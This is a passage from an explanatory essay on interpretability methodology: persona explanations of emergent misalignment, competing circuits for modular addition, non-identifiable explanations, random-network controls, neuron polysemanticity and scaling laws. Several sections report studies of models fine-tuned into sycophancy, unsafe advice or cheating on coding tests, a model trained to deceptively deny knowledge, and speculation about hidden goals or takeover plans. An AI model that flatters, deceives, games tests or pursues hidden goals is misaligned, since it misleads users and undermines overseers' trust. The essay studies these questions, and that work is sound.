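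The usual reply is that a trait explains behaviour if it predicts behaviours beyond those used to identify it, and if researchers can change the trait without changing those behaviours directly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) helps with the worry that a trait isn't a separate thing inside the model. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if that description gets some details wrong.

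His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. Five squares can form a "glider", a shape that moves one square diagonally every four steps, even though the squares themselves never move and the rules don't mention gliders. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict, without calculating what each square does, that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps if nothing is in its way.

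A glider can still be a cause in Woodward's sense. If someone erases a glider that is about to hit another shape, the other shape survives. This is compatible with the squares determining everything that happens, because changing the glider means changing some of the squares. A persona could be a cause in the same way, even if it consists of thousands of activations.

A trait can be a real pattern without being a cause, though. Block's imaginary machine replies in Aunt Bertha's style, and "talks like Aunt Bertha" is a far shorter description than the list of all its replies. But the only way to change the style is to rewrite the replies one by one.

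A high-level cause should also have definite effects. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines give the example of total cholesterol, which includes kinds with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind rises. If a trait is one cause, different ways of strengthening it by the same amount should have the same effects on other behaviours.

Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, using many training settings, and measured how often the models gave such answers on that subject and on others. They converted the rates with a function called the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns 16%, 50% and 84% into about −1, 0 and 1, and fitted a straight line for each pair of subjects:

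$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

When training could change every layer, results from different models fell close to the same line. That line also predicted the results of models left out of the fit, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers, where 1 is perfect prediction.

The results changed when the researchers trained only three layers. When models were trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself repair questions, the slope β was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Two models that had learned the medical behaviour well could give unsafe medical advice equally often but differ in how often they gave unsafe repair advice. So the effects of an "unsafe persona" of a given strength depend on how training produced it. Sycophancy looked much more like a single trait, because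 models were about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the one they had learned from, whichever layers the researchers trained.

Steering gives mixed results too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a vector made for that purpose in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen. The role vectors had low similarity to the purpose-made one, so sycophancy doesn't depend on a single direction. The paper acknowledges that different directions could still act through one mechanism.

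In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered models along vectors for traits such as altruism while the models played games involving cooperation and conflict. Steering changed both the models' choices and the reasons they gave, but the two sometimes diverged, which is hard to explain if altruism is the only cause of both. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with the refusal of harmful requests, so changing a trait can also change how safe a model is. In its experiments, the models usually became safer, with an exception for sycophancy in Llama, but each result comes from a single run. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng and Emami (2026) tested 53 traits in two models and concluded that persona vectors are more useful for understanding how behaviour is organised than for controlling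 it.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to manipulate a persona. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). They fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts, training each to mention goblins, flatter users, cheat on coding tests or reason briefly. The closer the training prompt's activations were to the default ones before fine-tuning, the more widely the new behaviour spread to other prompts. Distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

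They then changed the distance directly. They used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would have with no system prompt, then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt. They measured narrowness as how much more often a behaviour occurs under the training prompt than under other prompts. This gap fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

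The web text had nothing to do with cheating or flattery, so this meets the demand to change the cause without directly changing its effects. But "persona" may be the wrong word for what Zhao and colleagues changed. They taught the model to treat the playful prompt almost as if it weren't there, so the prompt could hardly keep triggering any behaviour, whether or not that behaviour expressed a character.

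### What would count against the account?

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model failed to portray a believable character because it drew on two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to simple yes-or-no maths questions and one who is knowledgeable. They also attribute some mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the model's limited abilities.

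These explanations may be right. But if human-like behaviour supports the account and all other behaviour counts as failed acting, hardly anything could count against it. A claim of failed acting therefore needs its own evidence. For example, a mistake caused by limited ability should become rarer in more capable models. Poor arithmetic can't explain the answer about 3 + 5, because the model had just calculated that the equation was true. If steering the Assistant's traits left this mistake unchanged, but altering a component that responds only to yes-or-no questions removed it, a local habit would be a better explanation than a confused character.

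A related criticism is that the account could have explained the opposite of emergent misalignment. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so the account would also have fitted the result if insecure-code training had left models otherwise harmless. The invented calculation assumes that malicious characters are twice as likely as careless ones to add the flaw. If both were equally likely, the probability of a malicious Assistant would never rise above one third. Defenders reply that the flaws in the real training data were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness.

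To settle this, researchers would have to estimate such probabilities before the experiment. They could have a pre-trained model write about many characters and count how often those who give bad medical advice also flatter, deceive or discriminate. If these counts didn't help predict which behaviours spread after fine-tuning, that would be strong evidence against the account.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge another problem with their evidence from inside models. Features that a chatbot keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret, and so to find, than those it acquires later. If half of the features that shape the Assistant were new, but researchers could interpret 40% of the old ones and only 5% of the new ones, about 89% of the features they understood would be old. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.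 But a few features can matter a great deal, as the toxic persona feature did in GPT-4o.

### Agency outside the persona

Fully understanding the Assistant's character might not explain everything that drives a chatbot. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is also agency outside the persona, where agency roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to fulfil them. On one extreme view, the network has alien goals and only pretends to be the Assistant. People often picture this as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in a friendly mask. At the opposite extreme, the network has no goals of its own and runs characters as an operating system runs programs.

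Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to use, for example by switching when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The chatbot would then reliably keep people engaged even if none of its personas had that aim. This pattern would have a shared cause, but studying the personas one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't the Assistant's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pre-trained model typically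 gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A network with its own goals might do this, but so might one in which the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, and Marks and colleagues don't think the result strongly favours either explanation. Anthropic is unsure whether the persona account will hold for future models, since longer post-training could make them less like characters from the pre-training text.

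A model can give the same answer by keeping one persona or by switching to another. In another of Marks and colleagues' examples, developers train a chatbot to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who knows what happened and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. If the character is lying, a direction that represents deception should be active during the denial, and weakening it might bring out the true answer. If the chatbot has switched characters, that direction should stay inactive, because the new character doesn't know what happened.

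## Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

A chatbot that denies knowing about the 2024 Olympics gives the same answer whether it is lying or playing an ignorant character. It is hard to tell which a large model is doing, so some researchers study networks small enough that they can write out the rival mechanisms exactly, or even list the explanations that fit.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

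On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this kind of addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. Two networks of similar design learned different methods.

Both networks usually placed the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The "clock" method adds these angles to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

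The "pizza" method uses the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers. For 5 and 8, this point lies in the direction of the hour hand at half past six. For 12 and 1, it lies in the opposite direction, that of the hour hand at half past twelve. Both points are therefore on the same line through the centre, as is the halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each other answer has its own line. The network finds the line closest to the halfway point, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

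This method cannot handle numbers that are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their halfway point at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12. The formulas that Zhong and colleagues give for the score of a possible answer c show the same weakness. If θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clock:}\quad & \cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big)\\
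\text{pizza:}\quad & \left|\cos\big(\tfrac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\big)\right|\cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The clock method always gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza method gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7, 0.71 for 5 + 8, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7. So two networks can give the same answers but score them differently.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. The scores for right answers depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the network whose attention was fixed at constant values, but not in the one with ordinary attention. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They also measured how a small change to each input number's vector would affect the scores. The pizza method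 averages the two vectors, so changing either should have the same effect, whereas in the clock method the effects generally differ. The average similarity between the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the other.

The pizza network could still add because it combined several imperfect copies of one method. Each copy placed the numbers around a circle in a different order, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. With one circle the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

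In this case, finer measurements settled a question that the answers alone could not, because Zhong and colleagues had thought of the pizza method. Someone who knew only the clock method would have found numbers arranged in a circle and a formula that explained three-quarters of the variance, and might have attributed the rest to noise. Some of the other networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither method.

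### Listing the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of an explanation rule out all but one. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

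They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "A and B". This requires deciding which activations count as 1 and which as 0, and there may be several ways to do so. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1.

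| Activations that count as 1 | What the neuron seems to compute |
|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | A or B |
| Above 0.5 | A |
| Above 0.8 | A and B |

Méloux and colleagues kept an interpretation only if they could also interpret the later neurons consistently with it. The average circuit still had 535.8 interpretations, and the whole network had about 45,500.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match with causal abstraction, checking whether the algorithm and the network responded the same way to corresponding interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

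As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

These counts make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. The three readings in the table each partly describe the same graded quantity, and a fuller description would include them all. Each of the 85 circuits could also be enough to do the task, so it would be a mistake to find one and call it the mechanism.

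It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which have to use their weights for a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers had only three neurons each, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model.

### When the mapping does the work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, causal abstraction needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Researchers usually allow only simple mappings, such as one from a direction in a layer to a single quantity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that allowing any mapping makes the test trivial. It proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then perfectly matches every network that performs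 the task.

Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. One is that every input leaves each layer in a different state, so that the state identifies the input. The other is that for every possible output, some state of the layer produces it. A complicated enough mapping can then, roughly speaking, work out the inputs from the states, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, and pick a state that makes the network give that answer. The network passes the test although the mapping has done the algorithm's work. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it performs the task.)

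A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn mappings from data. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one gave something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names.

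With a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, with random weights, on held-out examples. After training, the match was less accurate for the smaller models, which had failed to learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated mapping worked almost perfectly throughout training. A linear mapping came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

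A linear mapping is therefore a much better test, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. This matters most when a linear test finds no shared cause, because it may have missed one with a more complicated form. The theorem is a weaker objection to the candidate causes of emergent misalignment, because those are single directions or small groups of attention heads, which are far too simple to add an algorithm that the model doesn't have.

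### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested so many places that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability has a similar problem. It demonstrates this with a version of the language model BERT that has random weights and so has learned nothing about language. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% significance threshold. About ten in 200 tests of pure noise would pass, and a standard correction for the number of tests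 removes false results like these.

The correction doesn't help with their other result. A probe trained on the random model's activations could predict, better than chance, whether a review was positive. Even random weights give different activations for "dull" and "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Its success comes from the words in the review and the training of the probe. Researchers have to compare a trained model with a random one to find out what training has added. The paper lists earlier work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

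Its proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should first state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation e is then its average over the questions q:

$$L(e) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)$$

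D measures how far apart the two answers are. The evidence singles out an explanation only if that explanation alone has the lowest error. Suppose that unit L3 in the earlier network, which adds three numbers, stores the first number. A rival explanation is that L3 stores the sum of the last two. Both explanations predict the first exchange of activations correctly, so both have zero error on it, but the rival gets the second exchange wrong. If D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the rival's average error over the two exchanges is 0.5, while the true explanation's is 0.

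Researchers can therefore rule out rival explanations by asking more questions, but not by dropping some, because an explanation that answers every question perfectly also answers any subset of them perfectly. They can also consider fewer kinds of explanation, for example by allowing only linear mappings, but they should report that restriction as an assumption. If several explanations still fit, they should report all of them. Simplicity may not decide between them, as in one example in the paper where the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other.

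The paper also recommends comparing each result with what the same method finds in a suitable control, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained network, or the original data with shuffled labels. This can take little compute. If a result is stronger than those from all 20 random versions of the network, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The choice of control matters more than the number of controls. A network with random weights can't write a sentence, so beating one would prove little about the cause of harmful advice. The harmless fine-tunes suggested earlier for the three attention heads would be a much harder comparison. Statistics also can't test an explanation that nobody has proposed, as the pizza method showed. The paper says that its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, where researchers are still forming hypotheses.

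### Do models that behave alike work alike?

If models that behave alike also worked alike, researchers could use what they learn about one model to choose between explanations of another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave a reason to expect some similarity. They proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and tasks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways because they all model the same reality. Huh and colleagues compared models by checking whether they treat the same items as close neighbours.

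Networks with similar representations can use different mechanisms. A network that adds by the clock method and one that adds by the pizza method can place the numbers identically, in a circle like a clock face, with 12 between 11 and 1.

Two networks can also use the same mechanism but arrange the numbers differently. Suppose that a network places each number 150° further round the circle than the one before, so that 1 is where five o'clock normally is, 2 is where ten o'clock is and 3 is where three o'clock is. The clock method still works, because 1 and 2 are at 150° and 300°, which add up to one full turn plus 90°, and 3 is at 90°. But 12 is now between 5 and 7 instead of between 11 and 1. Spacings vary in practice. On the three main circles of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the numbers 0 and 1 were 17, 3 and 44 places apart.

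In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that features combining seemingly unrelated concepts carry over between language models with different architectures and training, and that these combinations systematically affect behaviour. This is better evidence of similar internals than a shared ability to do arithmetic, because we wouldn't expect two models to need the same strange combinations. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they could have the same associations and still use them in different ways.

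The Assistant Axis arranges characters similarly in three different models, so we can infer that the models distinguish characters in similar ways. We would need to intervene in all three to find out whether each model uses the axis in the same way to produce its answers.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network an explanation should mention. Many neurons are hard to use in an explanation because they seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them "polysemantic". The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons. Many researchers therefore study directions in the network's activations, or features that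 a second network extracts from them.

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire helped establish this view and now thinks it was mostly wrong. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are usually understandable as they are. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Unlike "cats and cars", that description predicts a response to the corners of pool tables, which the neuron does show. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that round shapes inhibit the neuron.

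Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His figures for language models attracted the most attention. Each neuron has two "poles", the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of its range. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

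As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% came from an automated project that wrote and scored explanations of neurons, whereas the newer figures count neurons that have one main job. GPT-2 XL's weights have not changed since 2023, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a different standard. Someone would have to apply both standards to the same neurons to find out how much of the difference is due to the tools. Sampling error is a minor issue by comparison, since for 500 neurons it is only about four percentage points either way.

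The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how many weak activations are included. Counting poles separately can also raise the figure, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two ends can count as two poles with one job each. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Other methods divide neurons more finely. *NeuronScope* (2026), for instance, describes how one neuron might be split into a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions.

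"One job with offshoots" is also easy to vary, since almost any odd response could pass for an offshoot. The neuron's training history can make the explanation less arbitrary. If the neuron began responding to "do it yourself" only after it responded to "diy", as Cammarata's account predicts, that order is evidence that the two responses are connected. A list of the neuron's final responses couldn't provide that evidence.

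In a November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which contains many groups of neurons called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the descriptions, another model could tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Its predictions of strong activations were good enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

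This is stronger evidence than a count of interpretable neurons, because the descriptions yielded predictions. But random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a text about Utah would test the description better than a recipe would. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that the descriptions are most precise for strong activations. A small average error could still hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations.

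A neuron's main job is not a full account of what it does. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects might also form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that under 0.01% of a leading model's computation is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't strictly contradict each other, because one could know the main job of every neuron and still not know how they combine to produce an answer.

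Méloux and colleagues, for example, searched for interpretations of their small network by treating each neuron as implementing a single logic gate, and still found about 45,500. Neurons with clear roles would reduce the choice of labels, but the 85 circuits would remain. Clear roles also don't disprove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, and a network could spread one concept over many neurons that each have a recognisable main role.

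If Cammarata is right, broad traits may have many small parts. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. He also expects "deception" to be a useful starting point that breaks down into finer building blocks. If so, a shared cause of several deceptive behaviours is more likely to be a group of neurons this specific, or a direction that combines them, than a single neuron for deceit.

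### What survives when several mechanisms fit

When several mechanisms fit the evidence, we can still draw any conclusion that all of them imply. Suppose that three circuits can each produce a model's flattery: neurons 1 and 4, neurons 2 and 4, and neurons 3 and 4. If no other circuit can, then even without knowing which one is the mechanism, we know that removing neuron 4 will stop the flattery, while removing neuron 1 might not.

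Claims about a shared cause need more care, because researchers usually find one circuit for each behaviour and then compare them. Suppose that either neurons 1 and 4 or neurons 2 and 5 are enough to produce flattery, and that either neurons 3 and 4 or neurons 6 and 7 are enough to produce dangerous advice. A researcher who finds the first circuit for each behaviour will see neuron 4 in both and may report it as the shared cause. A researcher who finds the second circuit for each will see no overlap. Removing neuron 4 would stop neither behaviour, because the second circuits would still work. An overlap between two circuits is therefore only a reason to test the shared part.

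The results of interventions also hold if their interpretation changes, as long as the description stays close to what the researchers did. When OpenAI's researchers weakened the toxic persona feature in their fine-tuned models, the models gave fewer misaligned answers. Any explanation of emergent misalignment in those models has to account for this, whether or not the feature represents a persona. The feature's name is an interpretation and might change, but a developer can still use the result to reduce misaligned answers in the same models.

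Evidence can also rule out one mechanism without establishing another. The network with fixed attention responded the same way to changes in either number, so it can't have been using the clock method. This would be true even if the pizza method were also wrong.

Predictions about new conditions are the most vulnerable, because explanations that have agreed so far can make different predictions there. For example, two networks that add perfectly may look interchangeable to a user until someone compresses both and keeps only one circle in each. The pizza network will then start to fail on numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle, while the clock network's mistakes won't depend on how far apart the numbers are.

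## Predicting from a regularity whose mechanism is unknown

Before a company trains a large language model, it must choose the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Such a model usually costs too much to train more than once, so the company chooses both using a scaling law fitted to many smaller models. Companies rely on these laws although nobody knows why they hold.

### A formula for a model's error

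Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

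E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by about 18%.

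DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(2.8\times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3\times 10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993$$

Nearly all of the avoidable loss is in the data term. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so DeepMind could have used roughly the same amount of computation to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term would then rise to 0.083, but the data term would fall to 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.937. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.6% to 14.4%.

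### How the first advice went wrong

DeepMind had built Gopher in line with the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and computing power, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They recommended training very large models on relatively little text. With ten times the computing power, a developer following them would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 or so.

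They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the final loss is best when the learning rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. Partway through a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Using these mid-run losses makes short training look less effective than it is, which helped distort the estimated balance between model size and amount of text. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had under 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly as models grow.

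So a curve can fit the data over an enormous range and still lead to bad advice. Varying the computing power by seven orders of magnitude doesn't reveal the effect of a learning-rate schedule that never changes. Knowing a mechanism can help by suggesting what to vary, and someone who understood how the learning rate affects loss might have seen the problem in advance. But Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the advice by varying the schedule, which their predecessors had held fixed, without explaining why loss follows a power law.

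They then tested their advice by training the model with 70 billion parameters, called Chinchilla. Its computing budget was about 190 times the largest in one of their main sets of experiments. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions in the academic test MMLU correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the test's 57 subjects. The prediction succeeded, although the result doesn't show that 70 billion was the best size. Chinchilla also used an improved training algorithm, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

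The best size is in fact hard to determine. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it by holding the computing power C fixed and finding the N at which the loss stops falling. The ratio of text to size at that point is

$$\frac{D}{N} = K\, C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where K is a constant. If α and β are equal, the ratio is the same for every budget, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule. With the published exponents, however, the ratio roughly doubles when the computing power grows a thousandfold.

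For Gopher's compute budget, the published constants give a best size of about 32 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion from the same formula, presumably because they used unrounded constants, and their other two methods gave over 60 billion. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results from a different collection of web text and got 70 billion. Yet the published constants predict a loss only about 0.006 lower at 32 billion than at 70 billion. Loss changes so little near the best size that a small error in the curve can move the recommended size a long way, so a law that predicts loss well can still be poor at choosing a size.

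*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. If Qwen2.5-3B was trained on all 18 trillion tokens that the Qwen Team collected, it was trained on about 6,000 tokens per parameter, 300 times the rule's ratio.

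### Proposed explanations of scaling laws

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask why loss falls as a power law and what determines the exponents. They answer, "We still do not know," and list several candidate explanations.

One factor in how fast the loss falls as a model grows is the number of independent ways the data can vary. If the data vary in only one way, a model with twice as many parameters can describe them in steps half as large. If they vary in ten ways, halving the steps takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many parameters, so the loss falls much more slowly.

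Another possible explanation is that the frequencies of skills follow a power law. Suppose a model learns separate skills in order of how often text requires them, and the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.34. After the model has learned n skills, the total frequency of the remaining ones is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.34. If the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its size, this produces the size term in the formula, with an α of 0.34.

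A third possibility is superposition. Concepts that share neurons interfere with one another, and the interference shrinks as the network grows.

If the skills account is right, the smooth curve is the sum of many small improvements that need not share any part of the model, whereas if superposition is responsible, one limitation of the whole network affects nearly everything it does. So we can't infer from the curve's regularity alone that the improvements share an internal cause, or that they don't.

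Simon and colleagues also think the exponents may depend on the network's design and the training algorithm. Their decisive test of an explanation is whether it can predict the exponents before anyone measures them, and no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings. They are optimistic because physicists also discovered many laws, such as Boyle's and Hooke's, before they could explain them. Hooke's law says that a spring stretches in proportion to its load. Engineers could use it without knowing about atomic bonds, as long as they didn't load a spring so heavily that it stayed stretched.

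### A trend that changed speed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and also applied to real work, within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

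The growth did speed up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, on the original tasks and on a revised set:

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the change already appears on the original tasks, but the drop from 109 to 89 days comes from revising the measurement. Predictions depend heavily on which rate is used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. After a year of growth, that would be about 19 hours at the slowest rate in the table and about 91 hours at the fastest.

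Part of the speed-up may come from the time scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range at about the time growth sped up. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of 60 minutes. This can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

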